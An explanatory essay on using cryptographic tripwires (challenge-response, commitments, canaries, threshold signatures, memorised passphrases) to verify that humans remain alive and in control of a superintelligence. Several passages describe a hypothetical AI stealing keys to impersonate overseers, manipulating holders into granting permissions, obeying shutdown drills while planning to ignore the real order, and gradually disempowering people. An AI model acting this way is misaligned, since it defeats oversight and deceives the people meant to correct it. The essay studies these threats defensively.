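# Cryptographic tripwires for verifying human survival and oversight under a superintelligence

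## The question and the cryptographic tools it draws on

A cryptographic tripwire for human survival is a hypothetical check that would show whether a particular person is still alive, free and able to oversee a very powerful AI. The idea comes from ordinary computer security, where people prove who they are by showing that they know something. Someone memorises a secret, publishes a sealed value to open later, or posts a signed statement every month, and other people watch for the right answer. They would take a wrong or missing answer as a sign that something had happened.

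Suppose an AI system runs a country's power grid, its telephone network and most of its factories, and an engineer named Ines Duarte is one of the few people with the authority to halt it. A colleague abroad, who has not met Duarte in person for two years, sends Duarte a random number over the network on the first of each month. Duarte uses a memorised passphrase to compute a reply, which the colleague can check without knowing the passphrase. This month a correct reply arrives after forty seconds, and the colleague has to decide what it proves.

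A correct reply proves that something with access to the passphrase, or to a key made from it, computed the reply during those forty seconds. The sender could be Duarte alone at the kitchen table, Duarte with a guard behind the chair, or a machine that obtained the passphrase before Duarte died. Duarte could also be in good health and entirely wrong about what the AI is doing. Inferring from the reply that Duarte is alive with intact agency requires several separate premises, any one of which can fail while the others hold.

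Duarte is the holder, the person whose survival and freedom are in question. The colleague is the verifier, who checks the response and draws a conclusion from it. The adversary is anyone who wants the check to pass even though the holder is dead, captive or deceived. This adversary mostly wants to avoid raising an alarm, which is an unusual goal in computer security, where someone who steals a password wants to gain access to something. A holder has intact agency if they understand their situation, decide without coercion or manipulation, and can refuse. Oversight requires intact agency and also requires that the holder's decisions change what the AI does.

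The question is hard because the adversary is a superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that far outperforms people at nearly every kind of thinking, including persuasion and research. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the term its usual definition in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported for the military news site Defense One that some experts think superintelligent AI may arrive as early as the following year. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, argues for limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people and for preserving individual agency. Anyone who takes those aims seriously will eventually want to check, from a distance, whether people are still in control.

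Cryptography looks promising for this because some of its guarantees hold however intelligent the attacker is. A superintelligence, for example, has no better way than anyone else to guess a truly random number. Vermeer and Heitzenrater build on this point in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, a summary of their work for the research organisation RAND. They imagine two people exchanging messages while an AI tries to listen in, with powers that grow from finding stored keys to inventing new physics. The two people respond by taking their keys offline, shielding their equipment against radio leaks, and moving to algorithms that resist quantum computers. Finally, they turn to a one-time pad, a random key as long as the message and used only once, which no amount of computing can break. Vermeer and Heitzenrater offer this as a hypothesis and do not promise perfect defence.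 Their scenario also assumes that both people are alive and free and need only to keep their messages private, whereas a survival tripwire has to show that people are alive and free.

### Tripwires that watch the AI, and tripwires that watch people

The ninth chapter of Bostrom's book includes a different kind of tripwire among the ways to limit what an AI can do. *Superintelligence 13*, a post for an online reading group on the book, summarizes the method as testing the system without its knowledge and shutting it down if it crosses some line. Developers might also add a honeypot, a temptation that draws a badly disposed AI into revealing itself.

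John Danaher describes Bostrom's three types of tripwire in a 2014 summary on the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies site. Behavioural tripwires are detectors around a confined AI that pick up attempts to get out, for example by radio. Ability tripwires regularly test for sudden gains in skill. Content tripwires monitor the AI's internal processing for suspicious changes, such as a change in how it represents its final values. Bostrom thought all three were useful during development but had limited trust in them. An advanced AI might subvert a tripwire in an unanticipated way, and developers who grew tired of repeated shutdowns might weaken the system themselves.

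All of these monitor the AI, whereas the tripwires at issue here would monitor humans, which changes the problem in three ways. First, Bostrom wanted controls in place before an AI reached superintelligence, because afterwards it might be impossible to constrain. A check on human survival has to work after that point, perhaps over networks that the AI already runs. Second, the check can't rely on surprise. A laboratory test may stay hidden from the AI, but a monthly exchange that many people depend on for years will not. Its designers therefore have to assume that the adversary knows everything about the scheme except the secret itself, an assumption cryptographers have worked on since Auguste Kerckhoffs set it out in 1883. Third, Bostrom's tripwires lead to the AI being shut down, while a survival tripwire only alerts a verifier, who may not be able to do anything about the problem.

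The same chapter of Bostrom's book discusses cryptography, but as a source of reward tokens for the AI, not as a way to check on people.

### The tools

The schemes people might use for such a check combine a few standard cryptographic tools. *A Tour of Emerging Cryptographic Technologies* (Garfinkel, 2021) explains several of them for readers with no mathematical background.

A cryptographic hash function turns any piece of data, from a word to a whole film, into a short code of fixed length. The widely used function SHA-256 turns "hello" into a code of 64 characters that begins 2cf24dba. With a capital H, the code begins 185f8db3, and the rest differs just as much. Anyone can repeat the calculation and get the same result, but nobody knows a practical method for finding data that yields a given code, or for finding two pieces of data that share one. Garfinkel compares hashes to fingerprints,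 which identify a person without otherwise describing them.

That nobody knows a practical method does not prove that none exists. Cryptographers rely here on a hardness assumption, an unproven belief that a certain mathematical problem takes too long to solve. Their confidence comes from years of failed attacks and is sometimes misplaced. SHA-1, an older hash function, was a standard for many years before researchers produced two different files with the same SHA-1 code in 2017. A few methods, of which the one-time pad is the classic example, need no hardness assumption and are secure even against unlimited computing power. This property is called information-theoretic security.

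A digital signature uses a pair of linked keys. The owner keeps the private key and gives everyone the public key. To sign a message, the owner feeds it and the private key into a signing algorithm, which produces a code called the signature. Anybody with the public key can run a second algorithm, which accepts the signature only if it came from that message and the matching private key. If one letter of the message changes, the check fails. Browsers constantly run this check to confirm that a shop's website belongs to the shop. Garfinkel also mentions Estonia, whose citizens sign contracts and official forms with keys on their identity cards and have produced hundreds of millions of signatures.

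An adversary can still record an old signed message and send it again. The usual remedy is a challenge and response. The verifier picks a fresh random number r and sends it. The holder returns s = Sign(k, r), where k is the private key, and the verifier runs Verify(K, r, s) with the public key K. Because r is too long to guess, nobody could have computed s before the verifier picked r. This is where the forty-second window in Duarte's case comes from. The exchange shows when s was computed, but not who or what computed it.

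*A-Tag* (Gharib, Burns and Zizi, 2026) addresses the same gap. Background software or malware can use a signing key stored in a phone, so a valid signature does not show that a live human was there. *A-Tag* proposes that the phone's secure hardware sign only after motion sensors detect the tiny movements that human nerves and muscles produce. In tests, the chosen detector wrongly accepted about 15 in 100,000 attempts on Android phones, based on 61,000 attempts, and none of 40,000 on Apple's system. These error rates are good for ordinary fraud, but Gharib, Burns and Zizi, who work at the company Aerendir Mobile, assume an adversary who cannot tamper with the detector or the secure hardware. That is a strong assumption to make about an AI that runs the factories. They also do not claim to show who held the phone.

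A secret is only useful if the adversary cannot guess it, and entropy measures how hard it is to guess. If a secret is one of N equally likely possibilities, its entropy is log₂ N bits, so each added bit doubles the number of possibilities. A random four-digit PIN has 10,000 possibilities, or about 13.3 bits. A computer that makes a trillion guesses a second can try every 40-bit secret in about one second, but would need about 38,000 years to try every 80-bit secret. The formula assumes that every possibility is equally likely, but people who choose their own PINs favor birthdays and 1234, which a good guesser tries first. The risk also depends on whether anything limits the number of guesses. A cash machine keeps the card after a few wrong attempts, but an adversary who has a hash or a public key computed from the secret can test guesses in private without limit. If Duarte's signing key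 is derived directly from the passphrase, an adversary can test guesses against the public key her colleague uses, so the passphrase has to withstand unlimited guessing.

A commitment scheme is the digital version of a sealed envelope. Suppose an analyst wants to predict an election but reveal the prediction after the vote. The analyst writes m = "the incumbent loses", adds a long random number r, hashes the two together and publishes the result, c = H(r, m). After the vote the analyst releases r and m, and anyone can recompute c and compare. The scheme is hiding if nobody can learn anything about the prediction from c beforehand. Hiding requires the random number, because without it a reader could hash "the incumbent loses" and "the incumbent wins" and see which one matched. The scheme is binding if the analyst cannot find a different prediction that fits the same c. Binding depends on the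 hardness assumption that nobody can find two inputs with the same hash. No ordinary scheme can be both hiding and binding against unlimited computing power.

People already use hash commitments in practice. WikiLeaks has posted hashes of unreleased documents on Twitter so that readers could later confirm that nobody had altered the files. Garfinkel notes that in at least one case the files and the hashes did not match. Readers can learn from a mismatch that something changed, but not who changed it or why. Similarly, if a holder commits to a phrase today and the commitment is opened in ten years, the opening shows that somebody had the phrase, but not whether it came from the holder's memory or a stolen notebook.

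Threshold secret sharing splits a secret among several people so that a set number of them can rebuild it and any smaller group learns nothing about it. Adi Shamir published the best-known method in 1979, and its two-out-of-three version needs only a straight line. If the secret is 7 and the randomly chosen slope is 4, the line is y = 7 + 4x. The three people get the heights of the line at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 11, 15 and 19. Any two of these points determine the line, which crosses x = 0 at 7. A single point doesn't reveal the secret, because for every possible secret there is a line through that point. Real systems do the arithmetic with remainders after division by a large prime, so that one share leaves every candidate secret exactly as likely as before. This secrecy is information-theoretic, meaning that more computing power does not help someone with one share.

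Vermeer and Heitzenrater suggest using shared-secret schemes to make it harder for an AI to get around a safeguard by manipulating one person. That seems right for this related purpose, but in a survival check, a rebuilt secret shows only that two shares were combined, and a single thief who stole both could have combined them.

A heartbeat is a signal sent at regular intervals, so that a missed one suggests something is wrong. Duarte might send a signed note every Monday, and if it hasn't arrived by Tuesday, the colleague starts asking questions. A dead man's switch acts automatically when the heartbeat stops, as a train's brakes do when the driver lets go of the pedal.

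A canary, named after the birds that miners took underground to warn them of gas, is a heartbeat that carries a particular statement. The best-known kind is the warrant canary, in which a company states every few months that it has received no secret legal order. If it then receives one that it may not mention, it leaves the statement out, and attentive readers infer that an order has arrived. This works only if the publisher remains free to stop. If an adversary can force or forge the next statement, readers cannot tell from the text alone that anything is wrong.

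### How little there is on the exact question

Almost nobody has published on whether a remembered secret, a commitment or a canary could certify that a named person is alive and still overseeing a superintelligence. The closest published work concerns authentication and the detection of live users, digital identity, resistance to coercion, code-breaking, warrant canaries, and safeguards or off-switches for advanced AI. Most of it deals with human opponents such as thieves, police forces and governments with court orders. A method's success against them is weaker evidence than its failure, because a method that failed would probably also fail against something more capable, while one that succeeded may have held only because the opponent lacked the means to break it.

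Recent work on telling people from machines has a different goal. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) examines digital credentials that let someone show an online service that they are a real person without revealing who they are. This is a sensible defence against large numbers of fake accounts. Gharib and colleagues also see it as a virtue that their tags identify nobody. But a survival tripwire has to identify the person, because Duarte's colleague needs to know which human sent the reply.

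A few forum posts are closer to the question in spirit but much weaker as evidence. One of them, *timestamping through the Singularity*, proposes fixing the dates of large archives before superintelligence arrives, which would protect documents but not people. Another, *Exploring last resort measures for AI alignment*, imagines a dead man's switch for humanity. People around the globe send regular signals, which are tracked on a blockchain (a shared record that many computers keep in step), and if the signals stop because everyone is dead, the AI's servers lose power. The post concedes that the idea may be naive and reports that a search found no related earlier work. It calls for cryptography that can withstand quantum computers, but does not consider that an AI might take people's keys and keep sending the signals itself.

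## Telling life, identity, agency and oversight apart

When a correct reply arrives, Duarte's colleague might want to conclude any of four things, each stronger than the last: that someone is alive at the other end; that this person is Ines Duarte; that Duarte has intact agency, and so is neither coerced nor deceived; and that Duarte has oversight of the AI. Each claim includes the weaker ones, since nobody can oversee an AI without intact agency or have intact agency without being alive, but none implies the next.

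A thief who has copied Duarte's key can answer the monthly challenge correctly. If the colleague also asks for proof that a live human is holding the phone, the thief can pass that test too, so life does not imply identity. Identity also does not imply agency. When kidnappers send a family "proof of life", such as a video of the hostage with that day's newspaper, the family learns that the hostage is their relative and is alive, but the hostage is still not free to act.

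People can also lose agency without a captor. A heavily sedated minister might recite a familiar passphrase out of habit without understanding why it was requested. An official might approve an AI's request after weeks of half-truths from it, without being threatened and believing the decision was freely made. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, warn of a modest version of this, in which future systems manipulate poorly informed users into granting them extra permissions. Those users would sign with their own keys, so the signatures would be valid.

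The British monarchy is an old example of agency without much power. Every Act of Parliament needs the monarch's assent, and no monarch has refused it since Queen Anne in 1708. A foreign observer could confirm that the monarch is alive, healthy and the true source of the assent without learning who makes the law.

### Six premises between a reply and a free person

To get from "a correct response arrived" to "this person lives with intact agency", the colleague has to assume at least six things.

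1. Only the holder has the secret. This supports the claim about identity. If the AI has a copy, the reply could have come from either of them.
2. A holder who is not free would withhold or alter the response. This supports the claim about agency, and it is the only premise that connects the reply with freedom from coercion.
3. The response comes from the living holder, who sees the real world. The first half supports the claim about life. The second half supports agency, because a person with false information about their situation does not understand it.
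4. The response is fresh and follows rules fixed beforehand. Freshness puts a date on the other claims, since an old recording shows only that Duarte was alive when she made it. The fixed rules stop people from explaining away a strange reply after the fact, for instance by putting a two-day delay down to network trouble.
5. Someone notices a missing or altered signal and acts on it. This supports all the claims for people who do not run the check themselves and who take the colleague's silence to mean that Duarte is fine.
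6. The mathematics holds. This supports identity and the date. If the AI can compute Duarte's private key from the public one, it can sign new replies without stealing anything.

A secret that only Duarte has (premise 1) does not guarantee that Duarte is alive (premise 3). Suppose Duarte leaves a program running on a locked laptop to answer the challenges, goes on holiday, and drowns. The program keeps sending correct replies, even though no other person has learned the secret.

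The colleague concludes that Duarte is free by elimination. If Duarte were captive, the reply would be missing or altered. It is neither, so Duarte is not captive. The logic is valid, but the conclusion depends on whether a captive Duarte would withhold or alter the reply. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the colleague starts out 90 per cent sure that Duarte is free, and a free Duarte replies correctly 99 per cent of the time. If a captive Duarte would give in and reply correctly 80 per cent of the time, a correct reply raises the colleague's confidence only to about 92 per cent. If she would do so just 5 per cent of the time, it rises to more than 99 per cent. Eleven more correct replies over the year may add very little, because a captive who gives in once will probably give in every month.

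The words "not free" are also ambiguous. If they cover everyone without intact agency, premise 2 is false, because the official whom an AI has misled sees no reason to withhold anything. If they cover only people who know that someone is coercing them, the premise is more believable, but it no longer rules out manipulation. Premise 3 partly fills this gap by requiring that the holder sees the real world, but an AI can also mislead someone by choosing which true facts to show. On the narrower reading, a verifier could therefore be right about all six premises and still be wrong about Duarte's agency.

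### Why no secret can establish oversight

None of the six premises is about what the AI does. To conclude that Duarte has oversight, the colleague must also assume that the AI and the machines it runs carry out Duarte's orders, even when the AI is pursuing a different goal. A correct reply doesn't establish this, because it is evidence of what somebody knows, and whether an order takes effect depends on switches, cables, guards and the AI itself.

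One possible answer is to make the machines depend on the secret. The forum proposal for a dead man's switch for humanity worked this way, cutting power to the AI's servers when people's signals stopped. A secret can give its holder some power. If Duarte encrypts a file and keeps the only key in her head, she controls who can read it, at least until someone opens it. But a power switch that checks her signature restrains an AI only while the switch stays in place and the AI has no other source of electricity. An AI that runs most of a country's factories could probably find another source. The claim that Duarte has power over the AI therefore still depends on a premise about the hardware, and her passphrase is no evidence for that premise.

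Watching an order take effect is better evidence. Duarte might order one power station to shut down every spring while the colleague checks satellite pictures to see the lights go out. But an AI that intended to ignore the one order that mattered would still have good reason to obey the drills.

People could also lose oversight without anybody defying an order. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. As AI replaces human labour and thinking, that need shrinks, and votes and consumer choices have less influence. Losses in one area lead to losses in others, because economic power shapes politics and culture, which in turn shape the economy. The paper describes a late stage in which people are sovereign only in name and oversight boards still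 exist but have no real control. It also separates relative disempowerment, in which people lose influence compared with AI systems, from absolute disempowerment, in which people can no longer secure even what they need to live.

In the relative version, Duarte could keep her title, her passphrase and a comfortable house. She could still press the button that halts the AI. But by then the hospitals, the food supply and everyone's wages would depend on the AI, so she would never dare press it, and the people around her would stop her if she tried. Her monthly replies would still be correct, fresh and sincere for decades.

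Nobody in this story is trying to fool the colleague. The six premises mostly defend against an adversary who wants the check to pass, and a tripwire needs an event to set it off. Gradual disempowerment may involve neither an adversary nor a triggering event. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and as the product of many agents, with no single defining event.

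Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, doubts that things would go so smoothly, arguing that Kulveit and colleagues include the feedback that makes the problem worse but leave out the feedback that would slow it, such as political opposition and open conflict. People respond to what they think a technology will do to them, sometimes before it arrives. Jedlička borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of a new technology opening a door that people still decide whether to go through. The criticism is fair for any forecast in which society slides towards disaster without resistance, but it does not show that resistance would succeed, and Jedlička offers the historical comparisons mainly as illustrations. The disagreement matters less to the colleague than one might expect, because Duarte's reply would be a poor warning either way. It would reveal the struggle over control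 long after strikes, new laws and public conflict had done so if Jedlička is right, and would never reveal it if Kulveit and colleagues are right.

To measure how much influence Duarte had lost, a verifier would also need to know how much she had at the start. *preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, a speculative post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that people may have begun losing influence well before AI. There is also no agreed definition of the end point. Stix and colleagues compared definitions of losing control over AI and found that some refer to control and others to oversight, and that they differ on whether people could ever regain control. This last difference matters for a tripwire because an alarm is of little use if nothing can be recovered. Stix and colleagues left human disempowerment out of their own scale because they thought it too uncertain.

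### The dispute of November 2026

In November 2026 several heads of AI companies argued in public about whether people should hand decisions to AI at all. The argument had been building since October, when Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, gave a lecture at Harvard on what Ball called the industry's "silent consensus" that machines will replace humans as the driving force in society. Ball said people hold this view because they "share the intuition that it is inevitable", not because they think it is good (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). Ball later adapted the lecture into an essay, *The Silent Consensus* (2026), and presented it as a personal view.

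In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios on 25 November that some employees of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, believe humanity will hand authority to superintelligent systems and in many cases should. They argue that once AI can cure diseases or prevent disasters better than any person, refusing to let it do so becomes irrational or even unethical. They give the example of self-driving cars, which they say people should prefer if statistics show they are safer. Mills also quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said in February that in safety-critical cases "we really want to turn it over" to AI. Amodei also said there would be "many cases where we do want to stay in charge", even if humans made worse decisions.

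Rival executives disagreed. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said, "I want people to have the agency over the future." Castro (2026) reports in the Newsweek article *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that Altman called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" at a conference the same month.

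Amodei replied within hours, calling the suggestion absurd and writing, "I do not believe that we should 'surrender human free will' to AI". Amodei argued that no gain in efficiency or safety would justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination", and that the Axios report had blurred the difference between an AI that governs society, which Amodei opposes, and an AI that completes a whole task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Axios stood by its report. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) also quotes Amodei's charge that the rivals repeat slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products".

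Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*, reports that Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman agreed with Amodei. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that Amodei had not addressed the earlier remarks. Commentators disagreed about how to read the denial. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, finds that it matches Amodei's public record and considers it obvious that people already delegate some decisions to AI. Mowshowitz's larger complaint is that no AI company has a workable plan for building superintelligence and keeping people in charge of it. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that one can reasonably infer support for a handover from Amodei's writing and from plainer statements by other Anthropic leaders.

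All of these executives sell competing products, so their words are weak evidence of how much control people will keep. Their dispute is more useful as a test of what "oversight" means. Amodei's distinction between governing and doing a task sounds clear when the task is driving a car. It is less clear when the task is running the power grid in Duarte's country, because an AI that nobody can remove from that task has a good deal of power over everyone who uses electricity. The colleague would do better to ask whether people can take the task back. If Duarte can return the grid to human operators next week, she has delegated the work but kept oversight; otherwise she has lost oversight of the grid, even if she still approves its annual budget.

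### A holder who gives authority away

Some people would willingly hand over authority to an AI. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes the blogger Scott Alexander on what he would do with a godlike AI once people were satisfied that it was fully aligned, meaning that its goals fit theirs: "I'd rather let it choose its own direction for itself and for humanity". Williams cites Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community supports a handover. This is one observer's guess, but it is enough to make a voluntary handover worth considering.

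Suppose Duarte spends a year studying the question, comes under no pressure, and permanently signs away her authority to halt the AI. The next morning she is alive, well informed and uncoerced, and she can refuse to answer her colleague's challenge. Her agency is intact, but she no longer has oversight of the AI. By these definitions, a tripwire for oversight should go off, which may be uncomfortable because nobody has wronged Duarte. It would show that a human check on the AI was gone, but not whether removing it was legitimate.

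The legitimacy of a handover depends on more than Duarte's choice. Teslo asks where the consent of most of humanity comes in, and Alexander's sentence does include the words "and for humanity". Duarte held her authority on behalf of a country, so while she can freely decide what happens to her own job, her decision doesn't establish whether millions of other people wanted to lose the ability to stop the AI.

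The definition is harder to apply if the handover covers Duarte's own life. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that a person cannot use their freedom to sell themselves into slavery, because the sale ends the freedom that was the reason for respecting their choices. Similarly, if Duarte lets the AI permanently decide where she lives, whom she meets and what she reads, she can no longer refuse, so she no longer has intact agency. The definition has to apply to her on the day of the reply, so a free decision ten years earlier is not enough.

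The colleague would have trouble seeing any of this from abroad. Duarte would send the same calm message with the same valid signature whether the decision to hand over came from honest study or from the AI's persuasion, and the signature doesn't record how the decision was made.

The requirement that the holder understand their situation raises a different difficulty, which is how much understanding to require. Castro quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, whose biggest fear is that within five to twenty years "all humans will just have no idea what is happening anymore", in finance, politics or science. Nobody in Harari's scenario is captive or drugged, but if intact agency required a full understanding of the systems that run the world, nobody in it would have intact agency, and probably very few people have it now. A workable standard has to be lower. Duarte should know enough to judge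 whether the AI ought to keep running and to notice if someone is lying to her about it. How much she needs to know would depend on the AI, and a verifier who understands the AI no better than she does may be unable to say.

### A group in which only some holders are free

A country might divide the authority to halt the AI among five people so that any three of them can order it. Suppose an adversary holds two of the five captive and both still reply normally to their challenges. Not all the holders are free, but the other three are, and they are enough to halt the AI. Whether "the group" has intact agency therefore depends on whether the verifier means all of the holders, some of them, or enough to halt the AI, and the verifier has to choose in advance. For oversight, the number that matters is how many free holders it takes to give an effective order.

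A threshold signature is a single signature that any t of n holders can produce together. If c holders are compromised (captive or deceived), a valid signature means that at least t − c free holders took part. With t = 3 and c = 2, that is at least one. Once c reaches t, the compromised holders can sign without any free holder. The free holders can sign without any compromised holder as long as n − c is at least t. In a group of five with a threshold of three, the third compromised holder lets the compromised holders sign alone and leaves the free holders unable to. Raising the threshold to four makes a false all-clear harder, because the adversary then needs four compromised holders, but it also lets two compromised holders stop the other three from halting the AI.

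The verifier needs at least an upper limit on c to use any of these figures, but can't observe c if captives reply as they normally would. Several holders can also lose their freedom at once. An adversary must succeed five times to kidnap five people in five cities, but one false story can deceive all five on the same day if they get their news through networks that the AI runs.

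## How strong a secret a person can keep in memory

The first of the six premises is that only Duarte has the secret. It fails if the AI can guess the secret or copy it from a notebook, a keyboard or Duarte's brain. A long random secret prevents guessing. Keeping it out of notebooks means Duarte has to remember it, and for decades most security engineers thought people couldn't remember a secret long and random enough to be worth the trouble.

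How long the secret has to be depends on how fast the adversary can check guesses. The times below are for trying every possible secret, so on average the adversary would find the right one in half that time.

| Random secret | Possibilities | At a billion guesses a second | At ten guesses a day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 bits | 1 million | a thousandth of a second | 290 years |
| about 38 bits | 248 billion | 4 minutes | 68 million years |
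| 56 bits | 72 quadrillion | 2.3 years | 20 trillion years |

Bonneau and Schechter (2014), in *Towards reliable storage of 56-bit secrets in human memory*, estimate that an ordinary processor can compute about ten million hashes a second, so only a hundred of them would be needed to make a billion guesses a second.

The fast column applies when the adversary can test guesses in private, as the AI can if Duarte derives her signing key from her passphrase. The slow column applies when a guard or a trusted machine handles every attempt. A guard would probably also call the police after seeing someone fail ten times.

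Joudaki, Thorpe and Vargas Martin (2018), in *Reinforcing System-Assigned Passphrases Through Implicit Learning*, cite an estimate that extra strength between about 20 and 47 bits gains a user very little. Twenty bits are enough to defeat guessing through a login page, but anything under 47 can still be guessed by an attacker who can test guesses privately. A 38-bit secret falls within this range, so its security depends almost entirely on whether something limits the attacker's guesses.

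### Learning 56 random bits

People tend to choose weak passwords. Bonneau and Schechter estimate from leaked password lists that the most common choices provide 6 to 8 bits of security, and that an attacker with good statistics could break about half of all accounts with around a million guesses per account. Random codes avoid this weakness, but a 2002 textbook they quote described humans as "incapable of securely storing high-quality cryptographic keys". Bonneau and Schechter suspected that login systems were to blame, because they show people a new password once and expect them to remember it permanently.

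To test this, they recruited 223 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, for what they presented as a psychology study of attention. Participants had to play a one-minute game 90 times within 15 days, logging in each time with their own password. For about four fifths of them, the login page also asked for a short random code, which it displayed above the box. With each login the code took a third of a second longer to appear, up to ten seconds, so people could save time by typing it from memory. Once someone had typed it from memory three times in a row, the page added a second piece, and later a third. The full code was either twelve random letters or six words from a list of 676. Both kinds have 26¹² possibilities, or 56.4 bits.

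Among those who finished, 94 per cent typed the whole code from memory, after a median of 36 logins. The added delay totalled less than twelve minutes over about ten days. At least three days after the study ended, Bonneau and Schechter asked people to recall the code without help, and 98 of 112 (88 per cent) got it exactly right. About sixteen days later they asked again, and 61 of 104 (59 per cent) got it right. About a fifth of participants admitted writing the code down, but they did no better than the rest on the first recall test. Four participants hid that they had learned the second piece of the code because they had realised they would then be given a third.

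Of the 182 people who had a code, 21 quit after two or three games, while nobody in the comparison group quit that early. About three quarters of those who finished suspected or knew that the code was the study's real subject, so they may have tried harder than an ordinary office worker would. This matters less for a survival check, since Duarte would know why she was learning the code and would have strong reasons to try.

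Practice seems to matter more than length. In *Context or Digits?* (2026), a study of logging in with virtual-reality headsets, people recalled six-digit PINs 73 per cent of the time in the second session and 77 per cent in the third. A six-digit PIN holds at most 20 bits, yet people failed to recall it more often than the 56-bit codes after three days. The studies differ too much for a strict comparison, but Bonneau and Schechter's participants had typed their 56-bit codes dozens of times. Joudaki and colleagues used much less practice in their 2018 study of 780 people. After about a minute of training, 88 per cent of those using the new method could log in a week later with four assigned words. The login screen showed each word among 31 others, which helped them remember but limited the secret to 20 bits.

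The drop from 88 to 59 per cent is the more worrying result for a tripwire. If Duarte uses her passphrase every month, each reply is also a rehearsal, and she will probably remember it. She won't get that practice with a second secret saved for emergencies, or with a phrase she commits to now and plans to reveal in ten years, unless she deliberately rehearses it. If the answer is then wrong, the colleague can't tell whether the AI has control of Duarte or Duarte has forgotten a word.

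Fifty-six bits may also be too few. Designers can slow down guessing with key stretching, in which the computer hashes the passphrase millions of times before using it. Duarte waits two seconds for her key, and the adversary has to repeat the same work for every guess. Bonneau and Schechter calculate that two seconds of stretching adds about 24 bits, for a total of 80. They estimate from Bitcoin, whose users earn coins by computing hashes, that breaking 80 bits would cost around a billion dollars. Bitcoin's machines computed about 2⁷⁵ hashes in 2013. By 2025 they were computing roughly 10²¹ a second, fast enough to reach 2⁸⁰ in about twenty minutes. Those machines are built for one job and couldn't simply be switched to guessing passphrases, but an AI that ran chip factories could build machines for that purpose.

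Bonneau and Schechter say that defenders can offset faster hardware by increasing the stretching as their own computers improve. That works for a login system that can update its records, but not for a public key that the adversary copied years ago. It also assumes that Duarte's laptop improves as quickly as the hardware from the AI's factories.

The simpler remedy is a longer secret. Each extra word from the list of 676 adds 9.4 bits, so ten words would give 94 bits before any stretching. The 2014 experiment stopped at six words, but people learned the second and third pieces faster than the first, so they showed no sign of reaching a limit. Blum and Vempala point out in *The Complexity of Human Computation* (2017) that schoolchildren learn the 272 words of the Gettysburg Address, and that the Japanese memoriser Akira Haraguchi learned 100,000 digits of π over ten to fifteen years. A motivated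 person can very likely remember a secret that no computer could guess, provided they keep rehearsing it.

### Working out the reply without a computer

To use her passphrase, Duarte has to type it into a machine, which turns it into a signing key and computes the reply. If the AI controls that machine, it gets the passphrase the first time she uses it, whether it is six words long or sixty. The obvious workaround is for Duarte to compute the reply in her head and type only that.

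Blum and Vempala tried to describe exactly what people can compute this way. In their model, a person has a large long-term memory that is slow to write to and quick to read, and a short-term memory that holds only two or three items, such as a digit or a place in a word. They count each mental step, such as recalling a digit or adding two digits. Learning a password method and its secret key may take two hours over a lifetime, including rehearsals, and working out one reply may take a minute. They assume a memory lasts if the person rehearses it at doubling intervals, from one hour to 64 years in their schedule.

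One of their methods, Skip-To-My-Lou, requires little arithmetic. The holder memorises a random digit for every letter of the alphabet. When challenged with a word, the holder adds the digits for its last and first letters and keeps only the last digit of the sum. If that digit is below 5, it becomes part of the reply. The holder then adds the digit for the second letter to this running total, applies the same rules, and continues to the end of the word. Blum and Vempala illustrate this with an easy map in which A is 1, B is 2 and J is 0, so that GMAIL becomes 7, 3, 1, 9, 2. Starting from 2, the running totals are 9, 2, 3, 2 and 4. The 9 is left out, so the reply is 2324.

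Twenty-six random digits amount to 86 bits, and Blum and Vempala estimate that someone can learn them in about half an hour, plus a similar amount of rehearsal spread over a lifetime. Guessing an 86-bit secret at a billion tries a second would take around three billion years. But every reply reveals something about the map, so they measure a method's security by Q, roughly the number of replies an adversary must see before it has a one-in-ten chance of answering the next challenge correctly.

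With a much simpler method, the secret can leak quickly. The holder memorises three words, say "adjust flight computer", and a spare letter, say x. For each letter of the challenge, the holder finds where it first appears in the three words and writes down the next consonant, or writes x if it doesn't appear. For "amazon" this gives "dpdxmx". Anyone who sees both the challenge and the reply learns that a becomes d, m becomes p and o becomes m. *Usability of Humanly Computable Passwords* (Samadi, Vempala and Kalai, 2017) cites an estimate that three or four such replies are enough to break the method. A version with a random consonant for each of twenty letters lasts for about seven replies. If Duarte replied once a month, the AI could impersonate her after three or four months with the three-word method and after about seven with the random version.

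Samadi and colleagues also ran the first user study of methods like these, with 66 people from Mechanical Turk. After training, participants needed 19 to 25 seconds to produce an eight-character password. About 60 per cent dropped out over the following month. In the last session, 12 people remained in the random-letter group and 14 in the three-word group, and only 25 and 42 per cent of them, respectively, succeeded without pressing a button that displayed their secret. The button carried no penalty, and some people surely left for reasons unrelated to difficulty, so Samadi and colleagues treat the resulting success rates of 9 and 18 per cent as lower bounds. Even so, the method takes a lot of effort to use, given that it fails after a handful of replies.

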